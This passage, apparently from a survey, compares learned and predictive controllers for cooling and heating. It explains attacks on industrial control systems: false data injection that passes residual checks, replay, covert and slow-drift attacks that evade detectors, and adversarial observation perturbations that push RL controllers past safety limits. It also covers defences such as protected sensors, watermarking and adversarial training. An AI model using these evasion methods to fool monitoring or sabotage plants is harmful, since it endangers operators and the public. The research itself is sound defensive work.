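The program's reward includes temperature penalties that begin to grow before a sensor reaches its limit. The team reports no violation of any safety or operational constraint. The measurements are the team's own, and four of the authors work for the data-centre company Global Data Solutions. In most data centres, they write, each cooling unit has a local PID controller, a simple type that reacts to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Staff tune these controllers by hand and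 run them conservatively to prevent overheating, which makes them easier for a new program to outperform.

Google's data centres are the most famous example, but sources disagree about whether their controllers count as RL. In 2016, Google's engineers reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy from following a neural network's recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. It contrasts the 40% figure with a rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction from MPC at Google's data centres. That system learned a linear model of the cooling from safe random trials. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) includes the same system in a survey of RL but describes it as MPC.

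Other sources describe Google's cooling controller as RL. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes DeepMind's RL algorithm for the data centres, which chooses a new configuration every five minutes. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres. The survey for economists still does not count the data centres as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control.

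I​n practice the two can be very similar. The chiller program compares the predicted energy use of many possible actions, which is close to what an MPC controller does. For someone deciding whether to buy such a system, the label matters less than the quality of the measurement, and here the documented figure is less than half the famous one. (The two are not strictly comparable, since one refers to energy and the other to cost.)

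Learned controllers are also used in power stations. According to the review of power systems, DeepThermal, another program trained purely on historical data, has "significantly improved" combustion efficiency in four large coal-fired plants in China. Without a percentage and a baseline, this improvement cannot be compared with the results from cooling. The review also lists an intelligent controller for gas turbines that the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy developed in 2019.

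### How much depends on the baseline

A comparison in a house shows how much the choice of baseline can change a result. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested an RL controller and an MPC controller for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. The house was heated by a heat pump, and its existing PID controller kept it at a constant 21 °C. Because the controllers had run in different weather, the team fitted a curve of daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each one and compared the curves over the same temperature range. The RL controller used 22% less energy than the existing controller and the MPC controller used 20% less, so the RL controller's saving was much smaller when measured against MPC.

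But the RL controller had saved some of that energy by keeping the house cooler. On one cold day its target was 19 °C, when the occupants had asked for 20 °C. The team therefore made a second comparison at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, and the savings fell to 7.3% for RL and 12.7% for MPC.

The published totals also allow a direct comparison of the RL controller with MPC, which is the second row of this table.

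| Energy use of the RL controller | At the same outdoor temperature | At the same indoor–outdoor difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the existing controller | 22% less | 7.3% less |
| Compared with MPC | 2.6% less | 6.2% more |

The same month of operation can therefore be reported as a 22% saving or a 6% increase in consumption. Most field trials report the kind of figure that comes first in the table. Even the 7.3% figure is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 15%.

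Mulayim and colleagues also cite a larger experiment, in a commercial building testbed, where a form of predictive control saved over 50% and RL saved 48%. These few results agree with most of the studies that Reiter and colleagues collected, which found that MPC did somewhat better than RL when its model was good. Mulayim and colleagues warn against generalizing from their own result, because it concerns two particular controllers and one house.

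Neither the chiller trials nor the published Yokkaichi results include a measured comparison with well-tuned MPC. An attempt at advanced process control had failed at Yokkaichi, which suggests that RL solved a problem the older methods could not, but the companies have published no data from it, so outsiders cannot judge how good the attempt was. Older work on data centres has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says early learned cooling controllers saved a little over 10% against manually configured baselines. It adds that researchers who build predictive models rarely measure how much energy the predictions save.

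The main argument for RL is that it could reduce engineering work. Luo and colleagues point out that MPC needs a detailed physical model of each building, which someone has to develop, validate and maintain. But their own RL project also required considerable engineering work. They found that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would work without major changes, and they spent a lot of time with Trane's engineers on constraints, data cleaning and tests.

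In the Indiana house, a doctoral student took about 45 days to develop the RL controller, using infrastructure from the MPC project that had taken about 150. Once the controller was running, failures in outside data services or the measuring system interrupted it five times, for about seven days in total, and each repair took between half a day and two days of work. While learning, the controller also arrived at a physically impossible value for the house's heat gain from the sun. RL was simpler to set up than MPC, but the team estimates that it was about 5 percentage points less efficient.

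### Trials without an adversary

All the savings above were achieved in ordinary operation. Neither Luo and colleagues nor the companies at Yokkaichi describe a test in which someone deliberately falsified a measurement, altered a command or tampered with the training data. This is understandable, since a production data centre tolerates no safety violations, according to Zhan and colleagues, and the operators of a chemical plant have even more reason to refuse a staged attack.

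A trial of this kind can still provide evidence about how often random failures occur. If the Yokkaichi controller needed manual takeovers at random, at a constant average rate of one every 280 hours, it would have only a 5% chance of running for 840 hours (35 days) without one. The 35-day run is therefore reasonable evidence that takeovers would be rarer than one every 12 days. By the same calculation, four years without a problem would be evidence for a rate below about one every 16 months.

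Both calculations assume that future conditions will resemble those in the trial. This is plausible for weather, wear and changes in feedstock, particularly after four years that included several seasons and shutdowns. However, an attacker can look for a combination of readings that never occurred during the trial and produce it on purpose, and more hours of normal operation do not make that combination any less likely.

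The accidental faults in these trials were the closest thing to an attack. In the house, the controller stopped when its data services failed, which is roughly what would happen if an attacker cut off its communications. The chiller plants had faulty sensors but could fall back on the old rules. These episodes show that the plants could keep running when data went missing or looked wrong. They provide much less evidence about false data that look right. For example, when two thermometers in the chiller plant disagreed, the controller adjusted its setpoint to account for the difference.

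A test of a controller under attack would have to start from a threat model and measure how much of the saving remains and how far the process moves beyond its limits. Such a test is best run on equipment that nobody depends on. Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare control methods that they could not risk in the production rooms. A testbed of that size would also suit experiments with falsified readings.

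## False measurements and the detectors meant to catch them

Most plants have more sensors than they need, and engineers use the surplus to check the readings against each other. If the meter on a water main shows 100 litres a second and the meters on its two branches show 60 and 40, the readings agree. If one branch meter shows 55 instead, at least one of the three is wrong. This kind of check can detect false readings only when they are inconsistent with other readings.

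### The residual test

Power grids use a formal version of the same check. In the usual simplified model, the state of a grid consists of the voltage angles at its buses, the junctions where lines meet. The control centre infers these angles from meters on the lines and in substations. Power engineers write

z = Hx + e

where z lists the meter readings, x the unknown states and e the small errors of the meters. The matrix H gives the readings that each state would produce, and plays the same role as C in the earlier equations. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The true equations are nonlinear, but engineers sometimes use this linear approximation, the DC power flow model, because it is quicker to solve.

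The control centre computes the state estimate x̂ by fitting the readings with weighted least squares, which gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the residual's length exceeds a threshold. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, an engineer can calculate the threshold from the acceptable false-alarm rate.

For example, a grid might have two states, x₁ and x₂, and three meters that measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Readings of (3, 1, 2) fit x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 exactly, so the residual is zero.

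Now suppose someone changes the first reading, so that the control centre receives (4, 1, 2). No pair of states fits, because 4 − 1 is 3, not 2. Least squares gives x₁ = 3.67 and x₂ = 1.33, which would produce readings of (3.67, 1.33, 2.33). Each received reading differs from its fitted value by 0.33, so the residual has a length of 0.58. If each meter has a standard error of 0.1, noise alone would push the residual above 0.26 only once in 100 tests, so the alarm goes off. The operator can't tell from the residual which meter is wrong, because all three readings are off by the same amount.

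But if the attacker also changes the third reading, the control centre receives (4, 1, 3). These readings fit x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 exactly, so the residual is zero again even though the estimate of x₁ is wrong by 1.

### False data that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to put into the estimate. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the control centre receives

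z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The meters would send these same readings if the grid's state were x + c and their errors were unchanged. The estimate therefore shifts by c and the residual stays the same. In the small example, c is (1, 0) and Hc is (1, 0, 1). A stricter threshold can't separate the false readings from the true ones, because both have the same residual.

Engineers already had methods for dealing with several bad readings at once, including errors that distort each other's residuals. But those methods begin their search only if the same residual test finds a problem. Teixeira, Sou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure Control Systems* that fault detection generally assumes simultaneous faults are not coordinated. Coordination distinguishes (4, 1, 3) from (4, 1, 2).

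In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n of the m meters can always find an undetectable change, where n is the number of states. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough.

In a large grid, an attacker may need to control only a few well-chosen meters, because each meter's reading depends on only a few states. In the 2011 paper's simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state. An attacker who cannot reach all the necessary meters can still shift the estimate by staying within the test's tolerance for noise. In the small example, raising only the first reading by 0.4 moves the estimate of x₁ by 0.27 and gives a residual of 0.23, which is below the threshold.

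### The difficulty of the attack

Liu and colleagues state that their attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which normally only the control centre has and which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages. The attacker must also alter meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or intercept their readings in transit. Similarly, Mertoguno and colleagues say that an attacker who wants to affect many different controllers in an industrial plant must inject many different signals in coordination.

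The damage from a wrong estimate depends on how the control centre uses it, and experienced operators may notice that something is odd. The linear model is also less accurate in large grids, which may limit the effect of attacks that rely on it. The result of 10 meters in 1,122 therefore shows a weakness in the test but gives little indication of how often anyone could exploit it.

However, attackers may need less detailed knowledge than it seems. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) show for the full nonlinear (AC) equations that residual tests may fail whenever the false readings are physically possible for the grid, regardless of how much the attacker knows about the model. This does not explain how an attacker who doesn't know the model would get such readings. One obvious source is a recording, since a complete set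 of past readings already obeys the laws of physics.

The operator's judgement also protects less when a program acts on the estimate directly. Liu and colleagues wrote about control rooms where people take part in the decisions, whereas the chiller plants carried out their setpoints automatically.

### Attacks that unfold over time

The grid test compares readings from the same moment. A state estimator in a control loop adds a check over time by comparing each reading with the value predicted from the previous state and the last command. If the level in a large tank appears to jump by a metre in one second, the readings fail this check even if all the level sensors agree.

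Teixeira and colleagues worked out which attacks can still keep the residual small, and sorted them by the resources they require.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must observe | What the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing about the model, for the false data | The sensor signals to record | The same sensor signals, plus some way to disturb the process |
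| Zero-dynamics | The exact equations of the process | Nothing | The commands to all actuators |
| Covert | The process, controller and detector in full | All sensor and command signals | All sensor and command signals |
| Bias injection | How the loop and the detector respond to a constant error | Nothing | Some sensor or command signals |

They staged most of these attacks on a laboratory process with four water tanks. A computer controlled the process over a wireless network, and a residual alarm monitored it.

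In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings while the process is steady and later sends them to the controller in place of the live ones. The recording looks normal because it came from the real plant. In the laboratory, the attacker replayed one sensor's readings and then opened the tap of an upper tank, which ran empty. The replay continued after the tap closed, until the process had returned to its setpoint, and the alarm never went off. Falsifying one sensor was enough because draining the tank affected no other measurement, and the attacker had to know the layout of the tanks to be sure of that. Teixeira and colleagues note that Stuxnet, malware that reached an industrial control system, could operate in a similar way.

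A zero-dynamics attack changes the commands sent to a process, not the sensor readings. In some processes, a particular sequence of commands can push an unmeasured part of the process away from its normal value while the effects cancel out at every sensor. The attack does little harm if this hidden deviation dies out by itself, but a deviation that grows by 50% at each step goes from 0.01 to about 10 in 17 steps. On the four tanks, such an attack emptied one tank in about 25 seconds. The alarm went off only after the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, when the commands no longer had the calculated effect.

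Whether the hidden deviation grows depends on the design of the process. The same four tanks can run in a different configuration where it dies out, so a designer can sometimes remove this weakness. Oversized pumps make the weakness worse because the attack can continue longer before the pumps reach their limits.

The covert attack is the most complete and the most demanding for the attacker. If false commands warm the water by 3 degrees, the attacker subtracts 3 degrees from the reading and keeps subtracting the right amount as the process responds, so neither the controller nor the alarm receives any sign of the change. The four-tank experiments did not include this attack.

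Bias injection adds a constant error slowly enough to avoid a spike in the residual. In the laboratory, it made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes without triggering the alarm. Teixeira and colleagues also calculated that the largest effect such an attack can have without detection is proportional to the alarm's margin, the distance between normal residuals and the threshold. Doubling the margin to reduce false alarms therefore also doubles the largest undetected effect.

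### Detectors that learn from normal operation

The residual test needs a model, and a large plant has far more than two states and three meters, so many researchers now learn the model from data. They train a program on recordings of normal operation, typically to predict the next readings from recent ones or to compress the readings and reconstruct them. The program then scores new readings by how far they differ from its prediction or reconstruction. Designers often set the threshold from normal data too, for example at the value that 99% of normal scores stay below.

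This is still a residual test, with a learned model in place of H. It can pick up patterns that no engineer wrote down, but false readings that resemble normal operation can still pass the test.

A detector could instead learn from examples of attacks. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) found in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that this requires extensive attack data, which real plants can hardly supply because someone would have to record and label the attacks. Detectors that learn only from normal operation avoid this problem but are difficult to tune, because engineers have little basis for choosing the settings without attacks to test against.

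Researchers score detectors on a few public testbed recordings that include staged attacks. The usual ones are SWaT, from a water treatment testbed; WADI, from a water distribution testbed; and HAI, from a testbed that combines industrial hardware with simulation. The most common score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attack moments that the detector flags). A detector with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F1 of 0.64.

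Detectors' reported F1 scores on the SWaT and WADI datasets vary widely between papers, so the highest ones don't establish that the problem is nearly solved. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists two methods that score above 0.97 on both. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and only 0.615 on WADI for its own detector, though that WADI score was the best among the methods it compared. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that some detectors reach very high recall on WADI by giving up much of their precision.

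Part of such a gap can come from how researchers score detectors. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of an attack gets credit for the whole attack. If it flags one second of a one-hour attack, its recall for that attack rises from 0.03% to 100%. The rule makes some sense, since one alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but a detector that raises alarms at random will also flag most long attacks at least once.

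### Alarms that do not keep their promised rate

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided point adjustment because earlier work had shown that it can inflate results. They tested five detectors on the three benchmarks and set a threshold that should have flagged 1% of normal moments. On SWaT, four of the detectors flagged 78 to 80% of the normal moments in the test recording. The fifth, GeCo, which builds a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

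Shi and colleagues calculated these figures by applying the same measure to the residuals of all five detectors, so the figures are not the false-alarm rates of the detectors' built-in alarms. They do show that normal operation in the test recording no longer resembled normal operation in the training data. For one detector, residuals during normal operation rose steadily throughout the recording. Shi and colleagues do not identify the physical cause.

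Three of the four detectors nonetheless ranked attacks fairly well. When a random attack moment is compared with a random normal moment, the attack has the higher score 81 to 85% of the time, depending on the detector. A study that reports only this ranking could therefore make a detector look useful even if its alarm would be on for most of the day with the threshold taken from the training data.

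A moving threshold, calculated from recent data, reduced one detector's false alarms from about 80% to 3.3% while still flagging 71% of attack moments. But recent data may include an attack. One attack in SWaT lasts ten hours, and when Shi and colleagues scored each moment against an earlier 12-hour window, three detectors became much worse at telling attacks from normal operation. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent helped only in some cases. A patient attacker could exploit the same weakness by changing the readings so slowly that the detector's baseline shifts with them.

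An operator who receives a correct alarm may still not know how to respond. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, point out that a sudden spike may call for an immediate shutdown, while a slowly drifting sensor may only need recalibration over several hours. They sorted short stretches of the benchmark recordings into five kinds of behaviour, including drift, spikes and repetition, and trained a simple classifier on them. On SWaT, the classifier's F1, averaged over the classes, was 85% when it only had to distinguish attacks from normal operation and 38% when it had to name the behaviour.

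Some of that drop is unavoidable, because identifying one of several behaviours is harder than answering yes or no. The labels also came from the researchers' own formulas, since the recordings mark only whether an attack was under way. A more robust finding is that the benchmarks contain different kinds of attack. Repetition dominates in WADI, sustained drift and oscillation are prominent in HAI, and many readings freeze in SWaT. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work at a plant where attacks take another form.

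No single detector catches every attack. *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compares two detectors that watch network traffic with two that watch the physical process, on a dataset containing both network attacks and physical manipulation. Each pair gave reliable alerts for attacks that the other pair missed. Running both types would catch more attacks, but the operator would also receive false alarms from both.

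### Rare attacks and frequent tests

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because a detector runs all the time. Suppose a detector tests the readings once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of tests. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the operator gets about 526 false alarms, or about three every two days. If a one-hour attack also occurs that year and the detector flags 90% of its minutes, that adds 54 true alarms, so about 9% of the 580 alarms are real.

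If an attack happens only once in ten years, the share falls to 1%. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also lower than any of the SWaT rates above. At 1.3%, the operator would get 19 false alarms a day, and at 80%, more than 1,100. People who receive this many alarms tend to stop taking them seriously.

The calculation somewhat understates the detector's usefulness, because the 54 true alarms come within one hour while the false ones may be spread over the year. An engineer could require three alarms in a row before alerting anyone. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,900 years, and the detector would almost certainly still notice the one-hour attack. But false alarms often aren't independent. When a pump ages or the season changes, the readings can stay unusual for days, and requiring three alarms in a row would then help little.

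All these rates also assume that the attacker ignores the detector. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can deceive learned detectors by making malicious inputs look like normal data.

### Protected and independent sensors

The algebra behind false data injection also shows how to prevent it. If the meters an attacker can't alter are enough on their own to determine all the states, any change to the other meters will be inconsistent with them. In the three-meter example, the operator could protect the first two meters. Any change to the third would then make the readings disagree, although a small enough change could pass as noise.

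This requires at least as many protected meters as states. In the 300-bus grid, that means about 300 carefully chosen meters out of 1,122, each with a guarded site and a trustworthy connection to the control centre. Protecting fewer still helps somewhat because it can force the attacker to gain access to more of the unprotected ones.

New sensors can also help. Liu and colleagues mention phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. Researchers have used these units to back up critical measurements, which no other meter can check, so that errors in those measurements show up in the residual. A new sensor adds less protection if it sends its readings through the same computer as the old ones, since an attacker who controls that computer can alter them all.

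### Watermarking

Teixeira and colleagues cite 2009 work by Mo and Sinopoli on countermeasures to replay attacks. The best-known countermeasure is watermarking, in which the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and keeps a record of it. Live readings then contain a faint response to the latest signal, while an old recording contains the response to an earlier one.

The random signal disturbs the process, so it continuously raises the control cost. The earlier one-line process, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), has a cost per step of 1.62 without a watermark, given its optimal gain of 0.618, perfect sensors and random disturbances of standard deviation 1. A watermark with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises the cost to 1.78, an increase of 10%.

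With that watermark, a simple correlation test needs about 220 steps to detect 90% of replays at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This takes less than four minutes if the controller acts once a second, but about 18 hours if it acts every five minutes, as in the chiller plants. A watermark half as strong would raise the cost by only 2.5%, but the test would need about 850 steps.

Watermarking works against replay because the attacker discards the live readings, which contain the response to the watermark. It does little against attackers who modify the live readings instead of replacing them. In a linear process, a covert attacker subtracts only the effect of the false commands, so the response to the watermark remains in the readings. It also remains when an attacker adds Hc.

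### Changing the configuration

An operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date. Suppose the operator changes the line in the small example so that the third meter reads 2(x₁ − x₂). The true readings are now (3, 1, 4). An attacker who still relies on the old H adds (1, 0, 1) and produces (4, 1, 5), but first and second readings of 4 and 1 now require a third reading of 6. The residual is 0.33, above the threshold of 0.26.

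Some attacks still go undetected after the change. Raising both states by 1 alters the first two readings but not the third, with either the old line or the new one, so the residual stays at zero. An operator therefore has to choose the change with particular attacks in mind. The protection also lasts only until the attacker learns the new configuration.

Switching takes the grid out of the configuration that the operator would otherwise have preferred, probably because it was the cheapest or the most reliable. It can also wear out equipment. The control centre has to update its H at the same moment, because otherwise the true readings (3, 1, 4) would fail the test for the old grid, with a residual of 1.15.

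## Learned controllers and perception models under manipulated inputs

Engineers test a learned controller on inputs like those it will meet in service and assume it will handle similar inputs equally well. An attacker who can alter sensor readings can search for similar inputs that the controller handles badly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen for its effect on the output. It may be small enough to fall within an alarm's noise tolerance.

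Changes chosen by an attacker affect a controller's output more than random noise of the same size because their effects add up. Suppose a controller uses 50 readings, as in the chiller plants, and each affects its output equally strongly. An attacker who shifts every reading slightly in the direction that raises the output gets 50 times the effect of shifting one. If noise shifts the readings by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 7 times (the square root of 50) the effect of shifting one.

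### False observations of a true state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which later work also uses. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind RL, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the adversarial version, an attacker shows the policy a false state from a permitted set, such as any state whose readings are all within 0.1 of the true ones. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

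Without an attacker, the best policy needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that when an attacker can alter the observations, a policy that acts partly at random can beat every policy that doesn't, and that sometimes no single policy is best in every state. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker receives no reward once the attacker swaps the observations, because it then takes the wrong action in every state. A policy that chooses at random still receives some reward because it ignores the observations, so the attacker cannot affect its actions. Choosing actions at random would be impractical in a real plant, but the example shows that an optimal policy's performance can depend entirely on accurate measurements.

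Once a policy has finished training, researchers can in principle compute the most damaging attacker with a step-by-step calculation much like the one for Q. That calculation takes too long in a large system, so they use approximate attacks. A better attack may exist, so the damage they report is a lower bound on the worst case.

### How an input error travels round the loop

The process x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with its optimal gain of 0.618, keeps 0.382 of its error at each step. Suppose the attacker can shift the reading by at most ε, and the policy's output changes by at most L times the shift. Each step then adds at most Lε to the state. At the next step, 0.382 of that is left and the attacker can add another Lε, so the total deviation is at most

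Lε(1 + 0.382 + 0.382² + …) = Lε/0.618

For the linear controller, L equals the gain. With ε = 0.1, the process can move by at most 0.1, and a constant error of 0.1 in the reading moves it that far. A learned policy could match the linear controller on ordinary readings and still have an L of 10, because its output changes sharply between some neighbouring inputs. The bound on the process's movement would then be 1.62.

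The process would reach this upper bound only if the policy were that steep, in the harmful direction, at every step. The bound can be loose. Suppose that, from every state a false reading could describe, the policy would shrink the error to 0.382 of its size. The action it chooses for the false state would bring that state towards the target. The same action moves the true state by the same amount, so the true state stays within 0.1 of the false one. The deviation then can't exceed 0.22, whatever L is.

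Training often doesn't support that assumption. If two thermometers in the same water have always agreed to within 0.02 degrees, the data contain no case in which they differ by 0.1, so nobody knows how the policy would respond to such a difference, and only the bound with L still applies.

### A voltage controller under attack

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the controller sets solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries. Its reward penalises voltage deviations, power losses and frequent switching.

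The attacker in this study knows the full trained policy and can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit, or 10% of the nominal value. A 5% deviation already counts as a voltage violation, so these perturbations are not small in practice.

In 50 simulated days, the controller had 650 voltage violations without an attack, or about one every two hours. It had 3,000 under an attack that calculated its input changes in a single step, and 5,437 under one that refined them over 20 rounds. The single-step attack lowered the reward more, from −7.11 to −23.34, compared with −19.96 for the refined attack, so measuring only the reward would have made the less dangerous attack look worse.

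Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose several separate measures for this reason. Their test case is an assistant that recommends actions to a grid dispatcher when lines are overloaded. They alter the assistant's inputs but not the simulated grid, and measure how often the recommendation changes, by how much, and how long the grid runs before it fails. They also track the reward per action, because an attack that causes no failure may still cause unnecessary switching, which costs money.

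*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 paper, examines attacks that alter the load on a power system. Effect sizes from grid studies don't carry over to a chiller plant or a waterworks, because those processes have different sensors and respond at different speeds, and their control policies may be more or less sensitive to changes in their inputs.

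### Unsafe behaviour behind a good score

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping safety violations below a limit. The resulting policies violate few limits in ordinary simulations, but Liu et al. showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (first appeared in 2022) that altered observations can make them unsafe. One of their attacks looks harmless by the usual measure because it steers the policy towards higher reward, which in a plant might show up as an unusually low energy bill. The attack works because the most rewarding behaviour often lies just beyond a safety limit.

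Two years later, in *Demo*, a short paper for the 2024 International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS), Jiang, Liu and Kong called their study the first to consider violating a system's safety in this way. The 2022 work has the better claim to being first, and the longer journal version of *Demo*, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), credits it. The ICCPS study added a comparison of attackers with different knowledge, on tasks that include a classic control problem.

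In that problem, a controller turns a motor to a target angle while avoiding two forbidden angles. In another, a simulated car drives in a circle between walls. Without an attack, the policies broke their safety limits in less than 1% of motor runs and less than 2% of car runs. The table gives the share of runs with a violation under attack. The fully informed attacker knows both the policy and the equations of the process, and the other knows neither.

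| Largest change to a reading | Motor, fully informed | Motor, uninformed | Car, fully informed | Car, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.8% | 13.2% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
| 0.05 | 19.4% | 14.8% | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| 0.10 | 33.6% | 19.0% | 84.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.15 | 46.0% | 22.4% | 90.4% | 19.2% |

Each task has its own units, so a change of 0.10 may be large in one task and small in another. Within a task, the attacker's knowledge helped most when the permitted changes were large. Attacks designed to lower the reward usually caused fewer safety violations than attacks aimed at the safety limit. The exception was the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where losing reward and violating the safety limit are nearly the same event.

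Even the uninformed attacker in these experiments knows which safety limits to target. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) infer the limits from records of the system's behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to know them beforehand. In a related study, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has no access to the controller, but has a simulator of the same task and 20 recorded runs of safe operation, which need not come from the controller under attack. This attack did more damage than every other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size.

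Operating logs therefore deserve more protection than their routine contents suggest, especially when a vendor wants to publish them for others to train safe controllers on. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulated cars, drones and other benchmark tasks, and the teams behind the ICCPS study and both follow-ups overlap.

### Perception and chains of models

An attacker can sometimes mislead a system without access to its signals by changing the scene its camera records. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, describes attacks of this kind that use a printed patch or a rearranged object. The camera records the scene accurately, the communication network delivers the image unaltered, and the actuator carries out its command, so ỹ = y and ũ = u in the notation of Teixeira and colleagues. The error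 arises inside the perception model, so encrypting and authenticating the signals can't prevent it.

A perception model also adds its own sensitivity to the loop. If a small change in the image can shift the state estimate by 5 times as much, and the policy multiplies an error in the estimate by up to 2, their combined L is up to 10. Testing each component separately might not raise concern about either. Ma and colleagues add that perception components rarely pass on how uncertain they are, so a controller may act decisively on an unreliable estimate. They make this argument for robots and vehicles in their survey, but the multiplication applies to any loop with a learned estimator.

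*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes systems that switch between operating modes, each with its own models. In each mode, the attacker has some probability of forcing a chosen action, which may move the system to another mode. The attacker's task is therefore a Markov decision process, and its solution gives the best attack in every mode.

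In a hypothetical plant, an attacker wants to force a shutdown. False readings can push the plant from normal operation into cleaning mode with a probability of 50%, or into low-load mode with a probability of 30%. The attacker can then force a shutdown with a probability of 10% from cleaning mode and 60% from low-load mode. With one try at each stage, the attack succeeds 5% of the time through cleaning mode and 18% of the time through low-load mode, so low-load mode is the better target.

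If the operator hardens the low-load model, the 60% falls to 10%. That route then succeeds only 3% of the time, so the attacker switches to the route through cleaning mode, which succeeds 5% of the time. The best attack during normal operation has changed, even though the operator did not change the models that run then. An operator who assessed only the hardened route would also overestimate the benefit, because the attacker's success rate falls to 5%, not 3%.

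Choi and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. The best attack while the car keeps its lane can depend on the models it uses for braking or parking, even if lane keeping uses none of the sensors those models use. The paper is a work in progress that presents a framework with illustrative examples but no field test. It assumes that the attacker knows all the modes and the probability of success in each, and that a failed attack has no effect. A real failed attack could put the system in a state neither side intended.

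### What robust training and certificates guarantee

Adversarial training is a defence that exposes the policy to attacked observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding such observations made training unstable in most of their environments or gave little protection against strong attacks. They instead penalised the policy during training when its choice of action differed much between a state and the nearby states an attacker was allowed to substitute for it. This improved robustness considerably, and in several environments the policy also performed better without an attacker.

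They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the loss caused by the worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for a single step. But the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the attacker can change the action probabilities by no more than about 0.01. The bound gives a reason to train with the penalty, but it would rarely reassure a plant operator.

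Adversarial training worked much better for the voltage controller. Chung and Zhang first trained their policy on ordinary operation, then added attacks to about half of the training. A version trained against the single-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the refined one. A version trained against the refined attack had no violations under either.

This protection did not seem to reduce performance when there was no attack. The second version earned −6.73, compared with −7.11 for the ordinary controller. However, the ordinary controller had also learned more slowly, so part of the difference may reflect a weak baseline. The test attacks had the same maximum size as those in training. The result supports protection against single-step and refined attacks of up to 0.1 on this network, but provides little evidence about larger changes or other attack methods.

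Other results are mixed. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint by Amiri, reports over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives on lane keeping and grid voltage control, with a minor loss in ordinary performance. In the demonstration-guided study of robot controllers, the adversarial training schemes gave inconsistent protection, but a penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed reduced the damage. So operators would have to test a defence on their own controller.

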